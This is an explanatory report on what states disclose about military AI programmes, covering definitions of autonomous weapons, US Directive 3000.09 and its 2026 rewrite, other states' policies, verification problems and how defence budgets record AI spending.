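# What states disclose about military AI programmes and how outsiders can verify it

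## Military AI, disclosure and verification: the basic terms

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any task, from ordering spare parts to picking targets. Governments disclose some information about their own programmes, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the law requires it. They withhold far more, partly because technical details could reveal a system's weaknesses to rivals. Other governments, journalists and researchers try to fill the gaps, and they most want to know whether a person or a machine decides to use force. Officials and critics often misunderstand each other on this question because words such as "autonomous", "transparent" and "verified" have several meanings.

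### Weapons, advice and administration

Much military AI has nothing to do with firing a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sorts the uses into command and control, intelligence, autonomy in vehicles and digital systems, logistics, training, and support work such as finance and recruitment. People often confuse three kinds of system within this range: autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and back-office AI.

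The US Defense Department calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from a person. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call this the most commonly cited definition, though other states define the term differently. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters, arguably meets the US definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon also recognises two related types. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but a person watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

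The US definition of autonomous weapon systems does not require AI. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. A state could therefore truthfully deny having AI weapons while owning thousands of autonomous ones.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who formally decide. The Israeli military's target-generation software in Gaza is one example. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, Marijan (2025) notes that Israel has released little about how this software works and denies using AI to select targets without human involvement. The boundary of this category is unclear. Hepworth and colleagues describe software that merges many sensor feeds into one picture for a commander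 and recommends nothing, but still influences what the commander decides.

Back-office AI does the administrative work common to any large organisation. For example, in October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that will use AI to manage its classification processes (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The software is not part of any weapon, but classification determines how much the public may read about weapons.

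Marijan writes that the main concerns for recruitment software are fairness, privacy and domestic employment law, while systems that bear on the use of force must also comply with international law. A budget figure or pledge that refers only to "AI" could cover any of these systems. A system's label can also become inaccurate, because a model built for logistics or surveillance can later be used for targeting, as Uppsala University (2026) warns.

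### Five matters a state can disclose

The scholars Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, quoted by Marijan, define political transparency as a condition in which outsiders can get information about a government's preferences, intentions and capabilities. For military AI, it helps to divide this information more finely, into intentions, rules, spending, inventory and use, because a state can disclose some of these without disclosing others.

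Intentions are what a government plans to build or do. At the end of September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for military drone operations. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covered the announcement that day. The working deadlines emerged later, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described internal guidance from early in the command's formation.

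Rules cover policy, doctrine and legal procedure. Legal procedure includes the legal review, in which a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct these reviews. A government can announce that it conducts them without publishing any.

Spending means how much money a state puts into a programme and under which budget headings. A budget line gives some idea of effort and priority, but it does not show whether the product works or what orders the troops who receive it will have.

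An inventory lists which systems a state has, and how many. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, cites an older model for this kind of exchange, the Vienna Document, an agreement among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Under it, governments supply photographs of their major weapon types and, for battle tanks, the gun calibre and unladen weight. Altmann would like a similar exchange for remotely controlled weapons that also records their size, but this information would not describe what the software does.

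Use is what forces do with a system, including whom they use it against, in what conditions, and what part they leave to a human. A case from Libya shows that use can be in dispute even when the capability is acknowledged. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) recounts that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology.

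### Two meanings of transparency

Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, a military's own understanding of how its systems work, from external transparency, its openness to other states and the public. A government that promises transparency about military AI may mean only the internal kind, which does not require it to disclose anything to outsiders.

Marijan draws on the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which divide internal transparency into two kinds. "Display transparency" gives operators a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. "Explainability" allows someone to reconstruct afterwards the reasons for an action or a recommendation. An army could fully achieve both without disclosing anything to outsiders.

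The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a US-led text of 2023 that 54 states had endorsed by January 2025, mixes the two meanings of transparency. Under its measure F, states should ensure that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Marijan reads this as a call for internal transparency, and it is hard to read it any other way. Endorsing states also undertake to make their commitment public and to "release appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures, but the text does not specify what information is appropriate or when they should release it. A ministry that kept excellent records, opened them to its own auditors and published a one-page statement of progress could reasonably claim to have met these commitments.

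The goals listed in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* include a commitment to "strong and transparent norms". "Transparent" here describes the norms, which anyone can read, not the weapons.

Governments also switch between the two senses of transparency depending on the setting. In March 2024, at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United States praised that forum as a place to promote transparency. Marijan thinks it meant the broader, political sense. In 2015, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had suggested connecting the two senses by having states tell one another about their procedures for deploying weapons and about the degree and type of human control in their various systems. That would give outsiders some view of the internal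 arrangements. It would also depend on those arrangements being sound, since a ministry that cannot work out why its own software flagged a building cannot explain it accurately to anyone else.

### From disclosure to verification

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will keep more than 200 armed drones, and one declares that it has 180, at four bases. That declaration is disclosure, but the other state has not yet verified it.

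Monitoring means collecting information to check against what a state has disclosed. A rival can photograph the state's bases by satellite and listen to radio traffic around them. In nuclear arms control, the United States and Russia relied mostly on their own monitoring of this kind, known as national technical means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. From the 1980s their treaties added data exchanges, notifications, and on-site inspections to confirm the data. New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. People without satellites or inspection rights can still gather open-source evidence, or publicly available material such as contracts, images, wreckage and testimony.

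Verification is the use of independent evidence to establish whether a statement is true or a state is keeping a commitment. A UN panel of government experts, quoted in a UNIDIR paper on arms control, described it as collecting, collating and analysing information to reach a judgement. In the example, the rival compares the declared 180 with its satellite counts and an inspector's tally from one base, then decides whether it believes the limit is holding. It need not be certain about every drone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has in the past judged verification by whether it was confident that it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, ten undeclared drones would probably not matter, but three hundred would.

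Without the limit, the two states could still warn each other before large drone exercises or swap lists of the types they fly. These are confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce mistrust and accidental conflict. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, distinguish them from traditional arms control by their purpose, which is to lower risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits or reductions. Only some include a way to check what the other side has reported.

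A numerical limit on armed drones is fairly easy to check, because arming a drone changes its body. Altmann lists bomb bays, machine guns and hard points (the attachment points for weapons), all of which an inspector can look for. For verification, he would prefer a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles, but he accepts that it is too late for one because about 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote in 2024.

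### Cheap talk and costly signals

Outsiders have no way to check much of what states disclose. The credibility of such a statement depends on what the state would lose by making it falsely. Bargaining theorists call a statement cheap talk if its maker loses nothing when it is false. A costly signal is an act or statement that would bring losses to a state that did not mean it.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a government would gain 10 units of advantage if its rival believed that a human approves every strike its drones make, but would lose 50 if exposed as lying. If the chance of exposure is 1 in 100, the expected loss from lying is only 0.5, so a dishonest government will make the claim as readily as an honest one and the rival learns nothing from it. If the chance is 1 in 2, the expected loss is 25, which exceeds the gain, so the claim gives the rival some evidence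 that it is true. In general, a signal separates honest governments from dishonest ones when honest governments expect to lose less by sending it than they would gain from being believed, and dishonest governments expect to lose more.

A parade of new drones is expensive, but it costs an honest state and a deceitful one about the same, so outsiders can infer little from it about either state's intentions. They can learn more when a state admits foreign inspectors at short notice, because a state with something to hide would risk being found out. An honest state still gives up some secrecy, which is a real loss and one reason security officials resist such inspections.

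Cheap talk can be true. A government may fully intend to keep a human in charge but have no way to prove it.

### Two identical drones

Under the US definitions, a single stored setting can determine whether a drone is a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon. Two drones could have the same airframe, camera, warhead, radio and processor, and run the same software to scan the ground and mark possible targets. A drone is semi-autonomous if the software then waits for an operator to press a key to confirm the target, and autonomous if it goes straight on to the attack. A technician could change this setting between flights.

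The two drones differ only in the rules that govern them and in how the force uses them, and an outsider has little evidence of either beyond what the state says. Even with the state's complete budget, a full list of its equipment and photographs of both drones, an outsider could not tell which was which. Film of a strike might show the same approach and the same explosion.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018) warned in a working paper that converting a semi-autonomous weapon to full lethal autonomy could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Kallenborn likewise writes that lethal autonomy might be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril are close to a real example. According to Just Security, an Altius can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself, and Anduril has marketed it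 as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described a stricter practice in which the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. If that is right, design choices and operating procedure keep the Altius semi-autonomous, and the public evidence for this is that interview.

Arms inspectors once had to distinguish between two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that shared an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons coming from each one, which differed because the warheads were different. Inspectors have no comparable physical quantity to measure on the two drones. They could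 ask to read the control software, but armed forces would regard that as far too intrusive. Altmann adds that even if the software passed inspection, the owner could upload a different version once the inspectors had left. He concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that such a weapon cannot attack autonomously.

The thought experiment does not fit every weapon. Kallenborn notes that a recovered drone with no apparent way to receive remote commands very probably operated on its own, while one without a specialised AI chip probably could not have. The hard cases are drones with both a radio link and a capable processor. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes a proposal to regulate features that outsiders can observe, such as size, weight and payload. Such limits would be easier to check, but a cap on payload would apply to both of the imaginary drones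 or to neither.

Even a reliable reading of the setting would not show how carefully the operator checks each image. The first drone's software accepts a confirmation whether the operator has studied the image or pressed "confirm" within a second of the prompt. The Political Declaration addresses this sort of problem by calling for training against automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine proposes. The problem is harder still with a decision-support system, because a person always gives the formal approval and an outsider would need to know how much thought went into it.

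## Policy and doctrine statements

Outsiders can learn from a published policy what terms a military uses for its weapons, which offices are responsible, and what steps officials should take before a weapon reaches the troops, but not whether anyone took those steps. The policy's value also depends on whom it binds, who may set it aside, and whether outsiders would notice if officials ignored it. Much of what journalists quote as "policy" is weak by these measures. An order that officers must obey, a minister's speech, a diplomat's paper for the Geneva talks, and an essay by a staff-college lecturer carry very different weight.

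### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is an order to the whole department, including the armed services. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012 and the current public version, which anyone can download, in January 2023.

The directive has three categories of weapon: autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous (a subset of the first) and semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons differ from the other two in how precisely the operator has chosen the target. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a "specific target group", and a weapon that then attacks that formation is semi-autonomous. If the operator names only a model of tank and leaves the weapon to find examples, the weapon is autonomous.

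The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the crew after launch, and homing missiles that lock on to a target only in flight. They qualify if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the missile's seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. A missile's classification therefore depends partly on how crews are trained to fire it, which outsiders cannot learn from a photograph or a parts list.

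Weapons in all three categories must allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it, so a commander could meet the requirement without approving each target.

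People often describe the directive as stricter than it is. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news stories, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose office handled the 2023 update, told reporters the same when it came out, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". A human "in the loop" usually means one who selects the targets, which is true only of the semi-autonomous category. The directive also contains an approval procedure for weapons that select their own targets.

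### The senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

That procedure has two stages. Before a service begins formal development of an autonomous weapon, it needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They must also verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request more input from the operator. The officials also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

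The service must return for a second review before fielding the system, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the research chief on the panel. The panel accepts plans at the first review but requires evidence at the second. The service must demonstrate that the controls, training and doctrine allow appropriate human judgment, and show through tests that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must have completed the full legal review. A department-wide working group supports the panel at both stages.

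The definitions of these stages exclude a good deal of activity. Formal development of a smaller programme begins only after the preliminary design review, so engineers can build and fly early prototypes before the panel's first review. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Footage of an American drone picking its own target on a training range would therefore not be evidence that anyone had skipped the second review.

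An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the panel approved. This threshold is hard to apply to machine learning, because an update that looks minor could still change how a weapon behaves. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that armed forces have strong reasons to retrain models on fresh battlefield data, and that even small changes to a dataset can significantly shift a model's behaviour. The directive requires further testing after such changes, but whether the weapon also needs a new approval is a matter of judgment. The working group advises on this if a service asks.

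The panel does not review cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapon systems, because the directive does not cover them. The last exclusion matters most for decision-support software, which may influence an attack without being part of any weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating the whole chain of software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

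Of the weapons that the directive does cover, four groups are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous ones;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
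- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The first exemption depends heavily on the word "intended". The drone with a software switch, described earlier, would need senior review if the service meant to use both settings, because the directive includes weapons with both modes. If the service declared that it intended to use only the semi-autonomous setting, the exemption would seem to apply. Commanders may not later use or modify the drone outside the exemption without approval. The department's acquisition rules should require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, but the directive does not require anyone to publish it.

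The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. A waiver covers only the two-stage approval. The duties to test the weapon, review its legality and preserve human judgment appear elsewhere in the directive and remain in force. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of each waiver, in a provision titled *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

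So the directive binds the department, but it is an internal order that the Secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Outsiders could rarely detect a breach. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson told DefenseScoop the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. A reporter who found a new autonomous drone in an army unit would not know whether the panel had approved it, an exemption covered it, the Deputy Secretary had waived the review or the service had ignored the rule. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

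### The rewrite ordered in 2026

Two documents from 2026 challenge this system. In January, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that encouraged the department to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as NOTUS reported. The strategy named seven leading projects, including one on drone swarms, and set up a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute. Directive 3000.09 is one such requirement, but it allows only the Deputy Secretary to waive senior review, and it is unclear how the two powers fit together. The strategy discloses much about intentions and deadlines but little about who decides to use force.

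The second document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. In it, President Trump gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and required a review of the directive every year after that. The update must account for fast-changing AI capabilities and "respect the chain of command". Trump did not specify which rules should change, whether the two-stage review should survive, or whether the public should see the result. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex within 90 days.

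It also rescinds the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and "associated guidance". That guidance included a public framework listing forbidden uses, including removing humans from the steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Officials were to write a new governance policy on the same 90-day schedule. The new memorandum binds government departments, but its closing provisions deny outsiders any right to enforce it in court. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes accountability as resting with the military chain of command, not external regulators.

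Senator Ruben Gallego tried to find out what the rewrite would change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he pressed Hegseth on the risks to American personnel. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from software that recommends targets, and requested answers by 26 June. About a week after sending it, he told NOTUS that he had received no reply.

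There is no good evidence that the Pentagon has published a rewrite. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline, still described the 2023 senior review as current and listed revising it among the remedies under discussion. This evidence is indirect, and the Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. In 2023 the Department of Defense announced its update in a press release, citing its commitment to being "a transparent global leader", so a quiet reissue would break with that practice. It might not stay quiet for long, because a 2023 law requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, and members of Congress could then raise it in public. For now, the January 2023 version is the latest that an outsider can safely cite.

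Congress could make parts of the policy harder to undo. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covered the committee stage of a defence bill that, according to NOTUS, would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress of incidents with autonomous weapons. It would also forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase taken from the directive that neither text defines. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, has urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the final act. The main gain for outsiders would be knowing that the rule still existed, because a Secretary can amend a directive alone but needs Congress to amend a statute.

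### China: official papers and military theorists

China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Its most specific public texts are papers for the Geneva talks. In 2018 its delegation proposed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal; it works without human intervention or control throughout the task; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and it learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

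Very few weapons would meet this description. No commander would want a weapon that cannot be recalled and attacks indiscriminately, and the laws of war already forbid such attacks. In a 2022 paper, China used the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The paper also described an "acceptable" class, which may be highly autonomous provided that it always remains under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war. China could therefore support a ban on the unacceptable class without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. In 2018, its delegation also supported a ban only on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would leave states free to develop them.

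The State Council's November 2025 white paper on arms control covers military AI alongside outer space and cyberspace, and calls on states to develop and use the technology prudently and responsibly. It is an authoritative statement of what China wants from international negotiations, but it is not an instruction to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which takes its orders from the Central Military Commission. The commission issued a new trial outline for joint operations in November 2020. State media announced its release, but the text stayed secret. Outsiders therefore do not know what rules bind Chinese officers who use autonomous weapons or who may waive those rules, which makes breaches hard to detect.

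Foreign analysts fill this gap with Chinese military writing on "intelligentized" warfare, which uses AI throughout command, intelligence and weapons. The term also has official standing. China stated in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities in his report to the 2022 Communist Party congress. These passages set a direction for the armed forces but do not specify which decisions a machine may make.

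The more vivid claims about Chinese military AI come from people below the level at which policy is set. Elsa Kania's 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* introduced many English-speaking readers to the idea that combat might become too fast for human minds to follow. She took it from Chen Hanghui, a scholar at a PLA command college. Another much-quoted prediction, that no people would fight on future battlefields, came from Zeng Yi, an executive of a state arms company, at a 2018 conference. Both men were in a position to know what Chinese officers were discussing, but neither was announcing a decision. The literature is also divided. Sam Bresnick's 2024 survey of Chinese journal articles for Georgetown University found many military and industry experts worried that AI systems were not trustworthy enough for war. Such writing is good evidence of what the PLA is debating, and it becomes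 evidence of policy when the same idea appears in an order, a budget or a training programme.

American military writing should be read the same way. A Chinese analyst who treated every article by a US Army major as Pentagon policy would badly misunderstand that policy.

### Russia, Britain, France, Israel and India

Russia's working papers for the Geneva talks describe a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. Russia accepts that people should control such machines but wants each state to choose the form of control, and it opposes a new treaty. It has told other delegations that its defence ministry adopted a concept in 2022 for developing and using weapons with AI. Foreigners know this concept mainly through Russia's own account.

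The British text closest to the American directive is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It contains instructions that the ministry and the armed forces must follow. It covers all AI, from office software to weapons, and requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for its safe and ethical use. It deals more with who must manage risk than with which attacks a machine may carry out.

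The main British source is the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It commits Britain to keeping "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The second option leaves a lot of discretion, because a crew that sets a search area and a time limit and then turns to other work might meet the requirement. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

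In 2019 France's armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said publicly that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond all human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly on engaging targets, beyond the framework set for it, and can act without any assessment of the situation by human commanders. The committee advised France to renounce such weapons but said the country could use "partially autonomous" ones, which may perform even the attack within limits that commanders have set. The committee's role is only advisory, and although the minister's pledge carries political weight, a later minister or president could revise it.

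Israel publishes less. Its diplomats have argued in Geneva that the existing laws of war are adequate and that people will remain involved in decisions on the use of force. In June 2024 its military released a short account of the data systems it uses in intelligence work. The military said analysts must independently check that each proposed target meets the requirements of international law and of military directives. Those directives are the binding texts, and they are secret. Outsiders therefore know that Israel says it has a rule, but not how thorough the check must be or when a commander may waive it.

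In October 2024, India's armed forces received a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI systems they might adopt, based on principles such as reliability, safety and transparency. The framework covers the quality of the technology, but India has not published a rule on which decisions a weapon may make. India considers a binding treaty on autonomous weapons premature and voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on the subject.

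The public texts differ most in their authority, as the table shows.

| State | Main public texts | Do they bind the armed forces? | Who can set them aside? | Could outsiders detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 | Yes | The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review; the Secretary can rewrite the directive | Rarely; the Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews |
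| China | Papers for the Geneva talks; 2025 white paper | No; the orders that do are largely secret | Unknown | No, short of a leak |
| Russia | Working papers for the Geneva talks | No; the 2022 concept may | Unknown | No, short of a leak or captured weapon |
| United Kingdom | JSP 936; 2022 policy | JSP 936 does | The ministry can amend its own rules | Rarely; a parliamentary inquiry might |
| France | 2019 pledge; 2021 ethics opinion | The pledge guides policy; the opinion is advice | The minister or the president | Only a flagrant one |
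| Israel | Statements in Geneva; 2024 military account | No; secret directives do | Unknown | Mainly through testimony and leaks |
| India | 2024 evaluation framework | As guidance for assessing systems | Unknown | No, since it sets no public rule on the use of force |

The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI collected states' views in one place but could do little to narrow these differences. The General Assembly resolution behind the report, which Russia and North Korea opposed, invited views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", but did not ask states to list systems, spending or approval procedures. As a result, the replies are mostly statements of principle. They are not binding, and are most useful for tracking a government's position over time or checking whether it uses different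 definitions in New York and Geneva.

### One loitering munition under several definitions

Applying the definitions to an actual weapon makes their differences easier to see. One example is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then attacks by diving into its target. Its crew launches it towards a ten-kilometre square of countryside to find one model of air-defence vehicle. It circles for up to an hour while its software compares camera images with stored ones. When it finds a match, it dives and explodes. The crew can call it off by radio unless the enemy jams the link, and the software does not learn in flight.

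Under the US directive this is an autonomous weapon, because the crew has chosen a type of vehicle, which the directive expressly distinguishes from a specific target group, and the munition selects the individual vehicle to attack. The radio link makes it operator-supervised, but no exemption applies because it is used for attack rather than defence, so it needs both senior approvals. The crew might instead see a column of six such vehicles on another drone's camera and order the munition to attack that column. If the same munition were used only in this way, it would be semi-autonomous and need neither approval.

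China's "unacceptable" class would not include the munition, because it seeks one kind of target, the crew can normally stop it, and it does not learn. Jamming would take away the crew's ability to stop it, but the other two differences would remain. The jammed munition would not fit China's "acceptable" class either, because people must be able to suspend those weapons at any time. Under the Chinese scheme, a weapon could therefore leave the acceptable class in mid-flight without entering the unacceptable one.

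Russia's definition excludes ordnance, and a drone that carries its explosive into a target vehicle is ordnance in the ordinary sense of the word. A reusable drone that hunted the same vehicle with missiles might meet the definition, if the crew's choice of area and target did not count as human involvement.

France would class the munition as partially autonomous, since it cannot rewrite its own rules and its commander has fixed the area and the target. Britain has no official definition. Its older military doctrine, from 2017, reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, which an image-matching program cannot do. Israel and India have not published definitions precise enough to classify the munition.

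The negotiators' 2025 working text in Geneva supported the American position. It characterised an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks, and the munition fits that description.

Of the seven states, only the United States clearly has a published national definition that covers this weapon. If the United States, Russia and France each bought a thousand of them and agreed to disclose how many autonomous weapons they had, the United States would have to report a thousand, while Russia and France could both truthfully report zero. It would be more useful for each government to disclose whether its weapon can choose an individual target after launch and whether a person must confirm that choice, without relying on the label "autonomous".

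## Defence budgets

A defence budget is often the most detailed document that a government publishes about its armed forces, because legislators want to know what they are paying for before they approve it. But officials choose which purchases to label as "autonomy" or "artificial intelligence", so the totals for these categories can change greatly without any change in what the troops receive.

### From a request to a payment

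American defence money passes through several stages, and news reports often mix figures from different ones. The president first sends Congress a request. Congress then passes two kinds of law. The annual authorisation act sets policy and permits programmes but, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 NDAA* notes, does not appropriate any money. A separate appropriations act provides the money. The Pentagon then "obligates" it, mostly by signing contracts, and pays the contractors as they do the work.

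Suppose the army asks for $100 million for a new drone and Congress appropriates $80 million. By the end of the year, the army has signed contracts worth $60 million, and the manufacturer has received $25 million. A journalist could truthfully report any of these four figures for the drone, but only the $25 million has been spent in the ordinary sense.

The gap between the money a legislature approves and the money officials obligate can be wide. In 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon a large one-time sum on top of its regular budget. Almost a year later, officials had obligated only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

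Officials can also move money between programmes after Congress has approved it, though larger transfers need the consent of congressional committees. The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) sets the baseline for these transfers in fiscal 2026. The budget shows what a programme actually received only two years later, in figures called "actuals". Even these deserve some caution, since the Pentagon recently failed its ninth audit, as Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports. Auditors could not confirm the accounts, though this does not mean that the money vanished.

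### Lines, justification books and secret sums

The basic unit of the American budget is the line item. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the lines for research, development, test and evaluation. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The R-1 and its companion list for procurement, the P-1, show past, current and requested sums side by side, so a reader can follow a line from year to year.

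Thousands of pages of justification books accompany the lists. The entry for a research line describes its purpose, divides the money among projects, and usually sets out what the office did last year and plans to do next. These pages are the best place to look for AI, because the titles of the lines reveal little. For example, the Navy requested $151.3 million in fiscal 2026 for line 0604027N, called Digital Warfare Office. The description in HigherGov's *Digital Warfare Office*, a commercial copy of the official data, mentions secure communications, artificial intelligence and decision-support tools. A reader can't tell from the title and the total how much of the money was for AI.

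The Pentagon sometimes publishes the amount it plans to spend on a weapon but withholds the quantity. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the army requests $6.1 billion for 1,429 PAC-3 air-defence missiles, or about $4.3 million each. The air force requests $990 million for a new air-to-air missile, but the public text does not give the number of missiles.

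In other cases the purpose is secret too. The same overview includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The only public description is that the money "will accelerate disruptive capabilities", with details available at a higher classification. The line lists also include lump sums labelled only "Classified Programs". Members of Congress with the right clearance can read the details in classified annexes. An outsider's total for military AI spending is therefore a minimum at best.

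### Counting AI inside larger systems

Spending on military AI is hard to count mainly because AI is usually one component of something else, which would be a problem even if the whole budget were public. The US sorts defence research money into "budget activities", which reflect types of effort, according to *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, from the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering (NCSES). These categories separate basic research from prototypes, for example, but not AI from engines. One activity covers software pilot programmes, but it includes all sorts of software, and plenty of AI falls outside it.

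Analysts can get very different estimates of AI spending from the same budget documents. If an uncrewed aircraft cost $2 billion to develop, including $100 million for the software that flies it and finds targets, an analyst who counts whole systems would record $2 billion. One who counts components would record $100 million, but only if the manufacturer or the Pentagon had published that figure, which they seldom do. An analyst who searches the budget justification books for "artificial intelligence" would record either $2 billion or nothing, depending on whether the entry used that phrase or another, such as "mission software". Keyword counts also rise when AI becomes fashionable, because programme managers have an incentive to mention it.

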